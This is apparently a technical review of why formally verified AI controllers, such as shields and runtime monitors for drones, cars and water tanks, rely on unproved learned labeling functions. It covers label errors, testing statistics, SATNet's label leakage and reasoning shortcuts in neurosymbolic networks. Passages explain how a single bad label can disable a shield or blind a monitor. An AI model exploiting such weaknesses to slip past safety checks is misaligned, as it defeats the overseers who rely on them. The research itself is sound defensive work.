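# Learned labeling functions as the unproved link in formally guaranteed AI systems

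## What a formal guarantee assumes about its labels

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it to check circuits, and software engineers to find bugs and security holes. Over the past decade, researchers have tried to apply it to machines that learn, such as drones and self-driving cars, because a learned controller can pass many tests and still fail badly in an untested situation.

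A formal guarantee is a proof about the labeled states of a model. It may show, for instance, that a car never enters a state labeled "collision". On paper, whoever writes the model decides which states have that label. In a working car, a neural network trained on examples usually assigns the labels, using camera images or radar echoes to decide many times a second whether "pedestrian ahead" is true. The proof takes the network's outputs as given, so whether the guarantee holds on the road depends on the network's accuracy, which the proof does not establish.

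### The parts of a guarantee

A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the situation, such as "an obstacle is ahead". A specification is a rule, written in predicates, that the system must satisfy. Engineers commonly write specifications in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators about time, such as G ("at every moment") and X ("at the next moment"). The formula G(level < 100) requires a water level to stay below 100 for as long as the system runs.

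A world model is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. In the simplest case, it lists the states and, for each state and action, the states that may come next. The labeling function connects the world model and the specification to the machine's sensors by mapping each raw observation to the truth values of the predicates. With five predicates, every camera frame becomes a row of five true-or-false values, and the specification applies to the sequence of rows produced over a drive.

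Many guarantees for learning systems come from a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions while the system runs. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a world model and a specification. Shields suit reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns from rewards by trial and error and will otherwise try dangerous actions as it explores. A runtime monitor only watches the running system and reports when the specification is violated or about to be, so another component has to act on the report. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe a common arrangement in which a monitor switches control from a capable AI-based channel to a simpler, conventionally engineered one. Both shields and monitors take labels as input.

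### Computing a shield on a small grid

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, explains the computation with a delivery drone that must not hit a building. A smaller version can be worked by hand. Columns 1 to 5 run from west to east, and rows A, B, C and so on run from south to north. A building fills cells 5A and 5B, and the other cells are open air. At each step the drone flies north or east, but a southwest wind may push it one cell northeast instead. The model has no probabilities for the wind. Instead, the wind is an opponent that always picks the worse outcome, which makes the problem a two-player game.

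The algorithm first marks 5A and 5B as unsafe. It then marks as dangerous any cell from which every available move could end in a marked cell. Cell 4A is dangerous because a move east hits the building with or without wind, and a move north hits it if the wind blows. The algorithm repeats this step with the enlarged set until a round adds no cells. Here the next round adds none, because the drone can always leave 3A or 4B by flying north. (In the article's own grid, the danger spreads backward over three rounds.) The shield then allows only actions that cannot end in an unsafe or dangerous cell.

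| Drone in | North may end in | East may end in | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A (dangerous) | 4B or 5B | 5A or 5B | nothing |
| 4B | 4C or 5C | 5B or 5C | north |
| 3A | 3B or 4B | 4A or 4B | north |
| 3B | 3C or 4C | 4B or 4C | north, east |

In 3A the shield blocks a move east into open air because the wind could force a crash from there one step later. Computer scientists call the unmarked cells the winning region. Each of these cells has at least one action that leads to another unmarked cell whatever the wind does, so a drone that starts in the region and takes only allowed actions never reaches the building. The backward pass takes time proportional to the size of the graph, and current methods can handle billions of states.

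A shield that assumes the worst-case wind can block nearly every action, so the article also describes probabilistic shields. These count an action as safe if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps is at or below a threshold, assuming the safest possible actions afterward. In a demonstration with a 5% chance of a gust at each step and a horizon of 20 steps, the drone learned a route between the buildings at thresholds of 3% and 5%, but took the long way around at a threshold of zero.

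All of this assumes that the shield receives the right cell. Suppose a camera-based locator reports 3B while the drone hovers in 4B. The shield looks up 3B, where both moves are allowed, and permits a move east that can take the drone into the building. This can happen even though the table and the algorithm that produced it are correct.

### What the proof covers

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, an early paper on shields for learning agents, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) prove a guarantee that depends on the true states only through their labels. If f is the labeling function, s₀, s₁ and so on are the true states, and a₀, a₁ and so on are the actions, their theorem is that the sequence (f(s₀), a₀), (f(s₁), a₁) and so on satisfies the specification.

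Their running example shows how much the guarantee depends on accurate labels. A tank has a capacity of 100 liters. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 liters flow in and 0 to 1 liter flows out each second, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The backward computation, on a game with 602 states, yields, among other rules, that the valve may not open when the level is above 93 liters, since three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 liters. If the gauge reads 5 liters low, it shows 92 when the tank contains 97, and the shield lets the valve open. With full inflow and no outflow, the tank overflows within two seconds, but the gauge shows only 95, so the sequence of labels satisfies the specification throughout.

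The theorem also requires the world model to be right. A shield has to work only in environments that fit the model, so Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won as soon as an observation arrives that the model rules out, and their construction permits every action from then on. A gauge that jumped from 50 liters to 80 within a second would produce such an observation. One bad label can therefore switch this kind of shield off, not just mislead it for a step.

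The guarantee is therefore that the specification holds if the environment behaves as the model allows and the labels are true. Researchers who build shields acknowledge these conditions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists among the method's limits that a shield cannot make a vision system classify an object correctly, and Könighofer's lecture *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding* (July 2026) started from the method's central assumption, an accurate world model. The condition on the labels is called the perfect-perception assumption, and *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) defines a "perfect-perception shield" as one that acts on true states.

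### Label errors and other faults

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that searches simulated scenes for ways to make a system break its specification. In one test, a self-driving car had to get around traffic cones that blocked the road and a broken-down car behind them. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was to begin changing lanes when that distance was less than 15 meters. The toolkit could vary the positions of the objects, the color of the broken-down car, and the cruising speed and reaction time of the self-driving car. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the broken-down car was orange. The lane change then began too late, and the two cars collided.

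That is a label error, because "cones within 15 meters" was true but the network's output labeled it false. A crash in the same place could have had other causes. The world model might have assumed more grip than a wet road gives. The specification might have required a distance from cones but left out the worker who was setting them up. Or the policy, the learned rule that picks the actions, might have steered badly even with the right distance. A shield can correct a bad policy, but it does nothing about the other faults because it inherits them.

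Replaying the run with true labels helps to tell these causes apart. If the crash disappears, the labels were at fault. If the specification was satisfied throughout under the true labels and somebody still got hurt, the specification left something out. If the specification was violated after the environment did something the model excludes, the model was wrong. Otherwise, the fault lies in the policy or the software around it. This replay is easy in a simulator, which holds the true position of every cone. After a real crash, investigators have to reconstruct those positions, and nobody has them while the car is driving. Dreossi and colleagues could score each simulated run with a monitor that received trajectories straight from the simulator. An onboard monitor that got its distances from the faulty network would have reported no violation.

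### Misses and false alarms

A miss reports a dangerous predicate as false when it is true, and a false alarm reports it as true when it is false. When the locator put the drone in 3B instead of 4B, it changed "a building lies to the east" from true to false, and that miss risked a crash. If it had put a drone that was really in 3B into 4B, the shield would have blocked a harmless move and forced a detour. If it had reported 4A, the shield would have allowed no action. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) identifies such stuck states as the tradeoff for its shield's added safety.

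Designers can sometimes tune a classifier to make misses rare at the expense of more false alarms, but false alarms can also be dangerous. Rueß and Burton point out, in discussing automatic emergency braking, that wrongful braking can itself do severe harm. A system that checks the road ten times a second with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check would brake unnecessarily about once every 100 seconds. Under some specifications, errors in either direction can lead to a violation. The water tank specification, for example, forbids both overflowing and running dry. A gauge that reads low lets the tank overflow, and one that reads high can keep the valve shut until the tank is empty.

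### How small the error rate has to be

A simple inequality shows what the labels contribute to the total risk:

chance of harm ≤ chance that some label is wrong during the run + chance of harm with all labels right

The proof applies to the second term. With a correct model, a correct specification and a worst-case shield, that term is zero, so the bound equals the first term. The sum is an upper bound because many label errors are harmless. For example, a car may fail to detect a pedestrian two blocks away who is walking away from the road. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues on these grounds that only sensing failures that would make a car break its safety rules should count. Using this to tighten the bound requires further analysis of which errors matter when, which adds its own assumptions.

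The first term grows quickly with the length of the run. If each step has an independent chance p of error, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a classifier with a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one miss over 1,000 steps on which there is something to miss is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, in which Butler and Finelli at NASA used the same formula for ordinary flight software, gives 10 to 100 cycles per second as a usual rate for control programs, so 1,000 steps take between 10 and 100 seconds. To hold the chance of a miss over those steps to 0.1%, the miss rate per step has to fall to about one in a million.

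Showing that a classifier is that good is a separate task. If its true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent test cases is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most p, a tester needs that chance to be 5% or less, which requires about 3/p test cases without an error. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where it gives an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had.

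| Miss rate per step | Chance of a miss in 1,000 steps | Error-free test cases needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3,000,000 |

Three million test cases is a large but not unreasonable number. The conditions on those cases are harder to meet. Each case has to contain the thing the classifier might miss, so empty roads do not count. The cases also have to resemble those the system will meet in use, and any difference (a distribution shift) invalidates the figure. If the classifier makes one error, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million cases. Someone also has to label every image, with an error rate well below one in a million.

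Whether labeling errors are independent matters more for testing than for the risk. If the chance of a miss at each step is p, the chance of at least one miss in n steps is at most n times p, even if the errors cluster, so a rate of one in a million caps the risk over 1,000 steps at 0.1%. In testing, however, errors on successive frames of the same street tend to occur together, so three million frames from a few hundred drives provide far fewer than three million independent tests.

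Stricter reliability targets would take too long to test. For a failure chance of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight at ten inputs per second, Butler and Finelli calculated a permissible rate of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Waiting for a single failure at that rate would take one test machine over a million years, and 10,000 machines 114 years. They concluded that testing cannot feasibly establish such reliability for life-critical real-time software, except in a very slow system that testers can run much faster than real time. The research organization RAND applied similar reasoning to cars in 2016. It said that showing a fatality rate no worse than that of human drivers would take 275 million failure-free miles, or about 12.5 years of nonstop driving for a fleet of 100 cars, in a passage quoted in the mailing-list thread *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (2018).

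### Why nobody can simply prove the classifier correct

Engineers usually avoid this kind of arithmetic by proving that a program is correct. A proof about a sorting program covers every list, so nobody has to test three million of them. The obvious suggestion is to write a similar proof for the classifier.

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) explain that a verifier needs a model of the system, a model of the environment, and the property to check. The property is easy to write down for a sorting program, whose output must contain the same items as its input, in ascending order. For a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, they ask what the specification would be. It would have to define which of all possible arrays of pixel values show a person, including people in costumes and people behind parked vans, but presumably not people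 on posters. Nobody has such a definition. On a slide about these hard-to-formalize tasks, Seshia asks how one would specify "a car". Engineers train networks for this work because they cannot write the rule, and the labeled examples they train on are a finite list of answers with no rule for the cases in between.

Mathematicians can prove other properties of a classifier. A well-studied one is robustness, or resilience, which means that no change to a given image smaller than some fixed amount alters the output. Rueß and Burton count it among the requirements that perception networks need beyond their training data, and it rules out some alarming failures. But a robust output can still be wrong. A network that output "no pedestrian" for every image would be robust on all of them.

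Seshia and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to state precisely and mentions no learned component. This is sound advice for testing, and it led to the discovery about the orange car. But the specification still needs a labeling function to determine the distance and what counts as an object. A program can look both up in a simulator, but on the road they come from sensors, and Seshia and colleagues note that the vehicle must use a set of sensors to check such a specification.

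A requirement on the perception network can also be derived from the safety of the vehicle. Rueß and Burton sketch a method that starts from the set of safe states and a known controller, computes which internal pictures of the scene would lead the controller to a safe action, and requires the network to produce one of those pictures whenever the real situation is safe. This requirement is often weaker than perfect recognition, since many mistakes would leave the controller's action unchanged. But as they observe in a footnote, its condition is stated in terms of the environment, while the output it requires is stated in terms of the network's internal picture. Checking the requirement over all images therefore again requires a rule for which images go with which situations.

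The gap between those two languages has an older name, which comes from Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad asked how the symbols in a formal system could mean anything without a human reader to interpret them. He compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each entry leads to other entries and never to the things the words refer to. The standard reply was to connect the symbols to the world through sensors. Harnad thought this reply badly underestimated how hard it is to pick out the objects that the symbols refer to.

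Harnad was concerned with minds. Engineers have a narrower problem, because the people who write a specification know quite well what they mean by "collision". A proof would still go through if every "collision" in it were replaced with "q7", so something outside the proof has to link the word to the event. Harnad proposed using feature detectors, mostly learned, to sort sensory input into categories and attach names to them, and he considered neural networks a natural candidate for the job. A pedestrian classifier is roughly that kind of device. Whether it responds to pedestrians, or to something that usually accompanied them in the training images, depends on the detector and cannot be settled by reasoning with the word "pedestrian".

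## Digit sums and Sudoku, where networks learned the wrong symbols

Engineers usually train a labeling function on images that people have labeled one at a time. This is slow and costly, so in the late 2010s researchers in neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with logic, looked for an alternative. If a program already contains the rules that lead from the symbols to a final answer, a network might learn the symbols from final answers alone. This worked on handwritten digits, but in other cases the networks gave the right answers while learning the wrong symbols, which undermines any guarantee stated in those symbols.

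### Learning digits from their sums

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) builds on ProbLog, an existing language for probabilistic reasoning. A ProbLog programmer attaches a probability to each basic fact, such as 0.1 for "burglary" and 0.2 for "earthquake", and the program computes the probability of whatever follows from them, such as "the alarm goes off". In DeepProbLog, a neural network can supply the probabilities of the basic facts.

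The first test was addition. Under the program's only rule, two images add up to Z if the first shows the digit X, the second shows the digit Y, and Z is X + Y. The digits are concepts, meaning named intermediate variables that a network predicts and a later stage uses. The labeling function is the network that assigns digits to images. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. Each training example consisted of two images and the sum of their digits, without labels for the individual images.

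Suppose the sum is 3. If P₁ and P₂ are the network's probabilities for the first and second image, the program adds up the four ways of getting there:

P(sum = 3) = P₁(0)P₂(3) + P₁(1)P₂(2) + P₁(2)P₂(1) + P₁(3)P₂(0)

Training adjusts the network to raise this number. The sum 3 alone is not enough to tell 1 + 2 from 0 + 3, but many examples together are. Let α(d) be the digit that the network assigns to images of d. Two images of the same digit have the sum 2d, so a network that gets every sum right must satisfy α(d) + α(d) = 2d, which gives α(d) = d. This argument requires that the network process each image separately and that the training data include, for every digit, a pair of images of that digit. Both conditions held in this experiment.

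A network with about 44,000 parameters learned the digits this way in only a few thousand training steps. It scored higher than an ordinary network trained to map a pair of images directly to one of the 19 possible sums. Manhaeve and colleagues then changed a few lines of the program and applied the same approach to three-digit numbers, after training on single digits only. The approach still worked, although accuracy fell somewhat because errors compound.

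### Sudoku from pictures

A person writes the rule in DeepProbLog's addition program. *SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) presents a system designed to learn the rule as well. Its network layer is built around MAXSAT, the problem of finding truth values that satisfy as many clauses as possible in a list, where a clause is a statement such as "A or not B". An ordinary MAXSAT solver doesn't work inside a neural network because its truth values jump between true and false, which gives training no slope to follow. SATNet replaces each truth value with a direction in space that can turn gradually. It also represents the clauses as adjustable numbers, which the layer learns from examples.

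SATNet's main demonstration was Sudoku, in which a player fills a 9 by 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 by 3 block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Nine true-or-false variables represent each cell ("this cell holds a 1", and so on), so a grid takes 729 variables. SATNet trained on 9,000 puzzles and their solutions, without being given the rules, and then solved 98.3% of 1,000 new puzzles. The better of two conventional networks solved 15.1%. When Wang and colleagues scrambled the variables to hide the grid's layout, SATNet's score did not change, while the conventional networks' scores fell to zero.

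For the visual version, Wang and colleagues replaced the typed digits with MNIST images and put a digit-recognition network in front of the SATNet layer. The combined system solved 63.2% of new puzzles. A puzzle had 36.2 given digits on average, so a recognizer with 99.2% accuracy reads all of them correctly only about 75% of the time (0.992^36.2). Against that ceiling, 63.2% looked very good, and the paper received an honorable mention for best paper at a leading machine learning conference. The system appeared to have learned both what the digits look like and how Sudoku works from solved puzzles alone.

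It had not. Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, a paper first presented in 2020, went through the published code and found that the training procedure compared all 81 output cells with the solution, including the cells that the puzzle had already filled in. With typed puzzles this does no harm, since the SATNet layer copies the given cells unchanged and they are always right. With pictures, the copied cells contain the recognizer's guesses. Comparing those guesses with the solution amounts to handing the recognizer a correct label for every given digit. Chang and colleagues call this label leakage. (The leakage in concept bottleneck models, the subject of the next section, is a different thing: extra information in a concept's value.)

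They then masked the given cells so that only the cells the system had to fill in counted. Accuracy stayed at 97.6% on typed puzzles but dropped to 0% on pictures, and the recognizer never did better than chance.

Chang and colleagues also reported that 8 of 10 training runs failed even with the leaked labels. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, traced this instability to the implementation and corrected it. Their stable version solved 66.5% of the visual puzzles with the leaked labels. Without them, it still solved none and got 11.2% of individual cells right, about what guessing among nine digits would give. So the leak still explains the original success, despite the implementation problem.

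### A simpler test, and a repair

Visual Sudoku is a hard test because a system must read about 36 digits correctly to solve one puzzle. Chang and colleagues therefore devised an easier one, the MNIST mapping problem. A network sorts each digit image into one of ten unlabeled slots, and the SATNet layer learns to match each slot to one of ten labeled outputs. Each task is easy on its own, so they set the pass mark at 99%.

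When its recognizer and logic layer had the same learning rate, SATNet averaged 19.9%, and 9 of 10 runs did no better than chance. An ordinary network without a logic layer averaged 72.1%. Chang and colleagues eventually reached 99.1% by giving the recognizer a lower learning rate than the logic layer, a different training algorithm, and a different output function. None of the configurations they tried solved visual Sudoku.

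Even a pass is weak evidence that each slot holds the intended digit. The slots have no labels, so a network can put every 3 in the slot meant for 7 and every 7 in the slot meant for 3, and the logic layer can learn to undo the swap. The final answers are then correct, but anyone who reads the slots as digits will mistake 3s for 7s and 7s for 3s.

Topan and colleagues found a way to solve visual Sudoku without the leaked labels. They first had a separate network sort the digit images into nine groups by appearance, without labels. Their method then only has to learn from the puzzles which group is which digit, while the SATNet layer learns the rules. It solved 64.8% of the puzzles, about as many as with the leaked labels. But the later steps failed unless the grouping was at least about 88% accurate, and 4 of 10 grouping runs fell short of that.

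This repair shows how much the early systems depended on MNIST. Handwritten digits fall into a small, known number of groups that look different from one another, and a program can sort them without labels with about 95% accuracy. Each image holds one centered digit on a blank background. Dashcam footage has none of these advantages. A pedestrian may be a few pixels tall or half behind a van, and the same frame contains traffic lights, cars and posters.

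The logic stage also usually fails if even one digit is wrong. When Topan and colleagues changed one given digit in typed puzzles, SATNet's success rate fell from 96.6% to 3.2% if the altered puzzle still had a solution, and to zero if it did not. By the formula that Wang and colleagues used for their ceiling, a recognizer with 95% accuracy would read all the given digits correctly in 16% of puzzles, and one with 90% accuracy in 2%.

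This research had long been weak at perception. Inductive logic programming, an older tradition of programs that learn rules from examples, took only symbols as input. Chang and colleagues considered SATNet's results on typed puzzles real progress in that tradition, but saw no progress on its difficulty with raw images. Systems that combined perception and reasoning usually had separately built parts for each. OpenAI's robot hand for the Rubik's cube, for example, used machine learning to move the fingers and a conventional solver to decide which side to turn.

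### Right answers from wrong symbols

Without the leaked labels, SATNet scored 0%, so its failure was obvious. But a network can get every answer right while using the wrong symbols, and its score then doesn't show the error. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of this kind of failure, which it calls a reasoning shortcut.

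Their setup has four parts. Each input x, such as an image, comes from true concepts g. A network predicts concepts c from x. Fixed and correct rules, β, turn concepts into a label, and training compares only that label with the true one. A reasoning shortcut is a way of assigning concepts to inputs that scores as high on the training data as any assignment can, yet differs from the true concepts. In the simplest case the network always turns the same true concepts into the same predicted ones, so a function α describes its behavior. It is then a shortcut if

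β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, but α(g) ≠ g for some g.

Further training does not help, since the score is already at its maximum.

The smallest example has two bits, a and b, and the rule "the label is 1 if a differs from b". Suppose the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| True a, b | True label | Predicted a, b | Label from the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
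| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

All four labels are right even though all eight bits are wrong. The table already contains every possible input, so more data of this kind would not expose the error.

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give a formula for the number of such mappings when the data cover every combination. The formula groups the combinations by label. A network can send each combination to any member of its own group without changing an answer, so a group of size n allows n^n mappings, and the total is the product over the groups. The two-bit rule has two groups of two, which gives 2² × 2² = 16 mappings, of which 15 are wrong. The parity of three bits (whether the number of ones is odd) has two groups of four, which gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings. The correct mapping is the only one possible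 only when every label follows from exactly one combination, and such rules are rare.

### Pedestrians and red lights

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Either one is enough, so the network can follow the rule without telling them apart. By the same formula, the three combinations that mean "stop" allow 3³ = 27 mappings. In one of them, the network turns on "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, and never turns on "pedestrian". The car would pass any test of its driving under this rule, but it would give a red light as the reason for stopping for a child on the crossing.

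Then somebody installs the trained network in an ambulance and adds a rule that, in an emergency, the vehicle may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians.

| Scene | Predicted concepts | Everyday rule | Correct action in an emergency | Action from predicted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | none | go | go | go |
| Red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | stop | go |
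| Both | red light | stop | stop | go |

In the last two rows, the ambulance drives at the pedestrian. The rules contain no mistake, and a proof that the vehicle never moves while "pedestrian" is true would succeed, because the network never sets "pedestrian" to true. In the terms of the previous section, this is a miss rate of 100%. The error does not show in the vehicle's behavior as long as "red light" triggers the same action.

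A conventional test on images labeled for pedestrians would reveal this immediately, but the approach was meant to make those labels unnecessary.

### When shortcuts can exist

Rules allow shortcuts when they have symmetries, meaning changes to the symbols that leave every answer the same. Swapping 0 and 1 is a symmetry of "a differs from b", and swapping pedestrians with red lights is a symmetry of "stop for either". In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) consider the digits 0 to 3, given that the images of 0 and 3 add up to 3 and so do the images of 1 and 2. A network that uses each digit once can assign the first pair in four ways (0 and 3, 3 and 0, 1 and 2, 2 and 1) and then the second pair in two, so there are eight valid mappings, seven of which are shortcuts.

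Takemura and colleagues show that trying every swap of two symbols does not find all shortcuts. For example, three images with the intended reading 0, 1, 2 might be subject to the rule that each digit is one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks this rule, but the readings 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 both satisfy it.

Gaps in the training data can also let a network learn the wrong digits. In a benchmark task called MNIST-Half, the training sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums are enough to determine the digits 0 and 1. But a network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 and still get all four sums right. Adding 2 + 2 = 4 to the data would rule out this misreading.

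The network's design also affects whether it learns the wrong symbols. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained networks on digit addition with every pair of digits in the data. They kept 30 near-perfect networks for each of three neurosymbolic methods and counted how many had learned a shortcut. When the networks could consider both images together before naming the digits, 97% of the DeepProbLog models had learned one, as had 83% and 100% of the models using the other two methods. Such a network can output "4 and 4" for a 3 and a 5 and still get the right sum. When the networks had to process each digit separately, none of the models learned a shortcut. The original DeepProbLog program processes digits separately, which largely explains why it learned real digits. This separation is easy to arrange for digits, which arrive in separate images, but harder for pedestrians and traffic lights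 in the same camera frame.

Before training, a designer would like to know whether a task has any shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. The problem is in coNP because a "no" answer always has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, namely a single wrong mapping that satisfies all the rules. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in coNP, including showing that a logical formula has no solution. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems in a time that grows only moderately with their size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Confirming that a task has no shortcuts may therefore require ruling out an enormous number of mappings.

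This is a worst-case statement, and particular tasks can be easy. Takemura and colleagues encoded the rules of eight tasks for a general-purpose logic solver, which listed up to 10,000 wrong mappings for each task in about half a second or less. They then removed the shortcuts by fixing one concept at a time to its correct value, which corresponds to collecting a label for that concept.

| Task | Concepts | Shortcuts found | Concepts fixed to remove them |
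|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR ("a differs from b") | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 8 |
| BDD-OIA (driving scenes) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 21 |

In the arithmetic tasks, the rules exclude most of the wrong mappings, and one or two labels exclude the rest. In the last two rows, the procedure had to fix every concept, so the rules saved no labels. These two figures probably overstate the number of labels needed, because Takemura and colleagues derived the rules for the non-arithmetic tasks from two to eight made-up examples each, and a full training set would exclude more mappings. They also report that the procedure failed on two other tasks, which is hard to understand, since fixing every concept leaves only the correct mapping by definition.

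The tasks come from rsbench, a benchmark suite that Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024 as a common set of problems with known shortcuts. It includes a tool that counts the shortcuts by going through every combination of true concept values. That works for small tasks, but the full Kandinsky task has 18 concepts with three values each, or about 387 million combinations.

### Remedies and what they cost

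The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In the two-bit example, a single image labeled "1" rules out the flip, as long as the same network reads both bits separately. Without that restriction, more labels are needed. For the parity of three bits, the counting formula gives more than one possible mapping until all eight combinations have labels.

Choosing which images to label reduces the number of labels needed. Takemura and colleagues list the mappings that remain possible and ask for the label on which those mappings disagree most. In their example with the digits 0 to 3, the correct label for the image of 0 leaves two of the eight mappings, and a label for the image of 1 leaves one. The method requires a list of the possible mappings, which becomes unmanageable in large tasks.

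Training on several tasks at once can work just as well without any concept labels. If the network has to answer both "does a differ from b?" and "are a and b both 1?", it can no longer flip 0 and 1 and still get every answer right. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested this with three pairs of digits. They measured concept quality with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a network makes few misses and few false alarms. A DeepProbLog model that learned only the sums scored 0, one that learned only the products scored 37.6, and one that learned both together scored 99.8. This approach requires a second task that uses the same concepts and breaks the symmetries of the first. For a car, "stop" and "go" decisions under an emergency rule would work, but collecting them requires examples of ambulances near pedestrians.

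Reconstruction adds a second network that must redraw the input from the predicted concepts. This penalizes a network that gives two different digits the same name, since the name no longer determines which digit to draw. For three-bit parity, it cuts the number of mappings from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576. It does not penalize a network that consistently writes 7 for 3 and 3 for 7, because swapping names loses no information.

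Marconato, Vergari and colleagues compared these remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, where training includes only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then read even digits as odd and odd digits as even and still get every sum right, much as 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both make 12. Besides DeepProbLog, they tested Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, two methods that penalize a network during training for outputs that break the rules. They also tried an entropy term, which pushes the network to use all the digits about equally often. The concept scores were as follows.

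| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedies, the three systems scored 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1 on the sums. A developer who looked only at those scores would have been satisfied with the second and third systems, even though they got almost every digit wrong. No single remedy worked for all three, and the combination that worked best for two of them left the other below 50.

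Other researchers accept that some shortcuts will remain and try to make the network uncertain about the concepts involved, as in the 2024 method BEARS. Developers usually do this by training an ensemble of several networks, each of which may settle on a different valid mapping, and averaging their outputs. If half of the networks take a pedestrian for a red light, the average gives each concept a probability close to 50%, which a monitor can treat as a warning. The average does not show which reading is correct. An ensemble also helps only if its members disagree, and networks with the same design and data may all learn the same shortcut.

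A single network often cannot express this kind of doubt. In the two-bit example with true values 1 and 0, a well-calibrated answer would be 50% for "1 and 0" and 50% for "0 and 1". But DeepProbLog treats the two bits as independent, so giving each bit a 50% chance also puts 25% on "0 and 0" and 25% on "1 and 1". The predicted chance that the bits differ then falls from 100% to 50%. Training penalizes that heavily, which pushes the network toward confidence in one reading, whether or not it is correct.

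All of this gets harder with real images, such as the driving frames in BDD-OIA. The dataset has 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as "obstacle" and "road clear", and four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right). Marconato, Vergari and colleagues chose DeepProbLog for it because it is the only one of the three methods that guarantees that the output obeys the rules. Trained on the actions alone, it scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. For some actions, the network predicted the same concepts for every scene. The guarantee still held, because it covers only the relation between the predicted concepts and the chosen action.

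With concept labels, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2. A network trained on the concept labels alone scored no higher on concepts, at 60.3, so most of the remaining errors came from ordinary difficulty in recognizing the images rather than from shortcuts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an August 2026 overview of the field by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, still lists finding an effective remedy that doesn't require extensive labeling as an open problem.

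The labels were not fully reliable either. In many BDD-OIA scenes where the car could turn left, the annotations marked the concepts required for a left turn as absent. Every version of the system trained by Marconato, Vergari and colleagues learned to predict them as absent too.

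## Concept bottleneck models and what their named concepts carry

Most remedies for reasoning shortcuts depended on labeling at least some concepts. Concept bottleneck models use concept labels for the whole training set. A network learns to predict these labels, and a second stage computes the final answer from the predictions. The values passed between the stages are usually numbers rather than yes-or-no statements, and they can hold information that the concept names do not mention, even though the named concepts look like predicates that a person can read and a verifier can write rules about.

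### From image to concepts to answer

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard design. A first network, g, turns an image x into k concept values, and a second network, f, computes the answer from those values alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). A developer can build such a model from an ordinary image network by resizing one layer to k units and adding a training penalty for each unit whose value differs from its concept's label.

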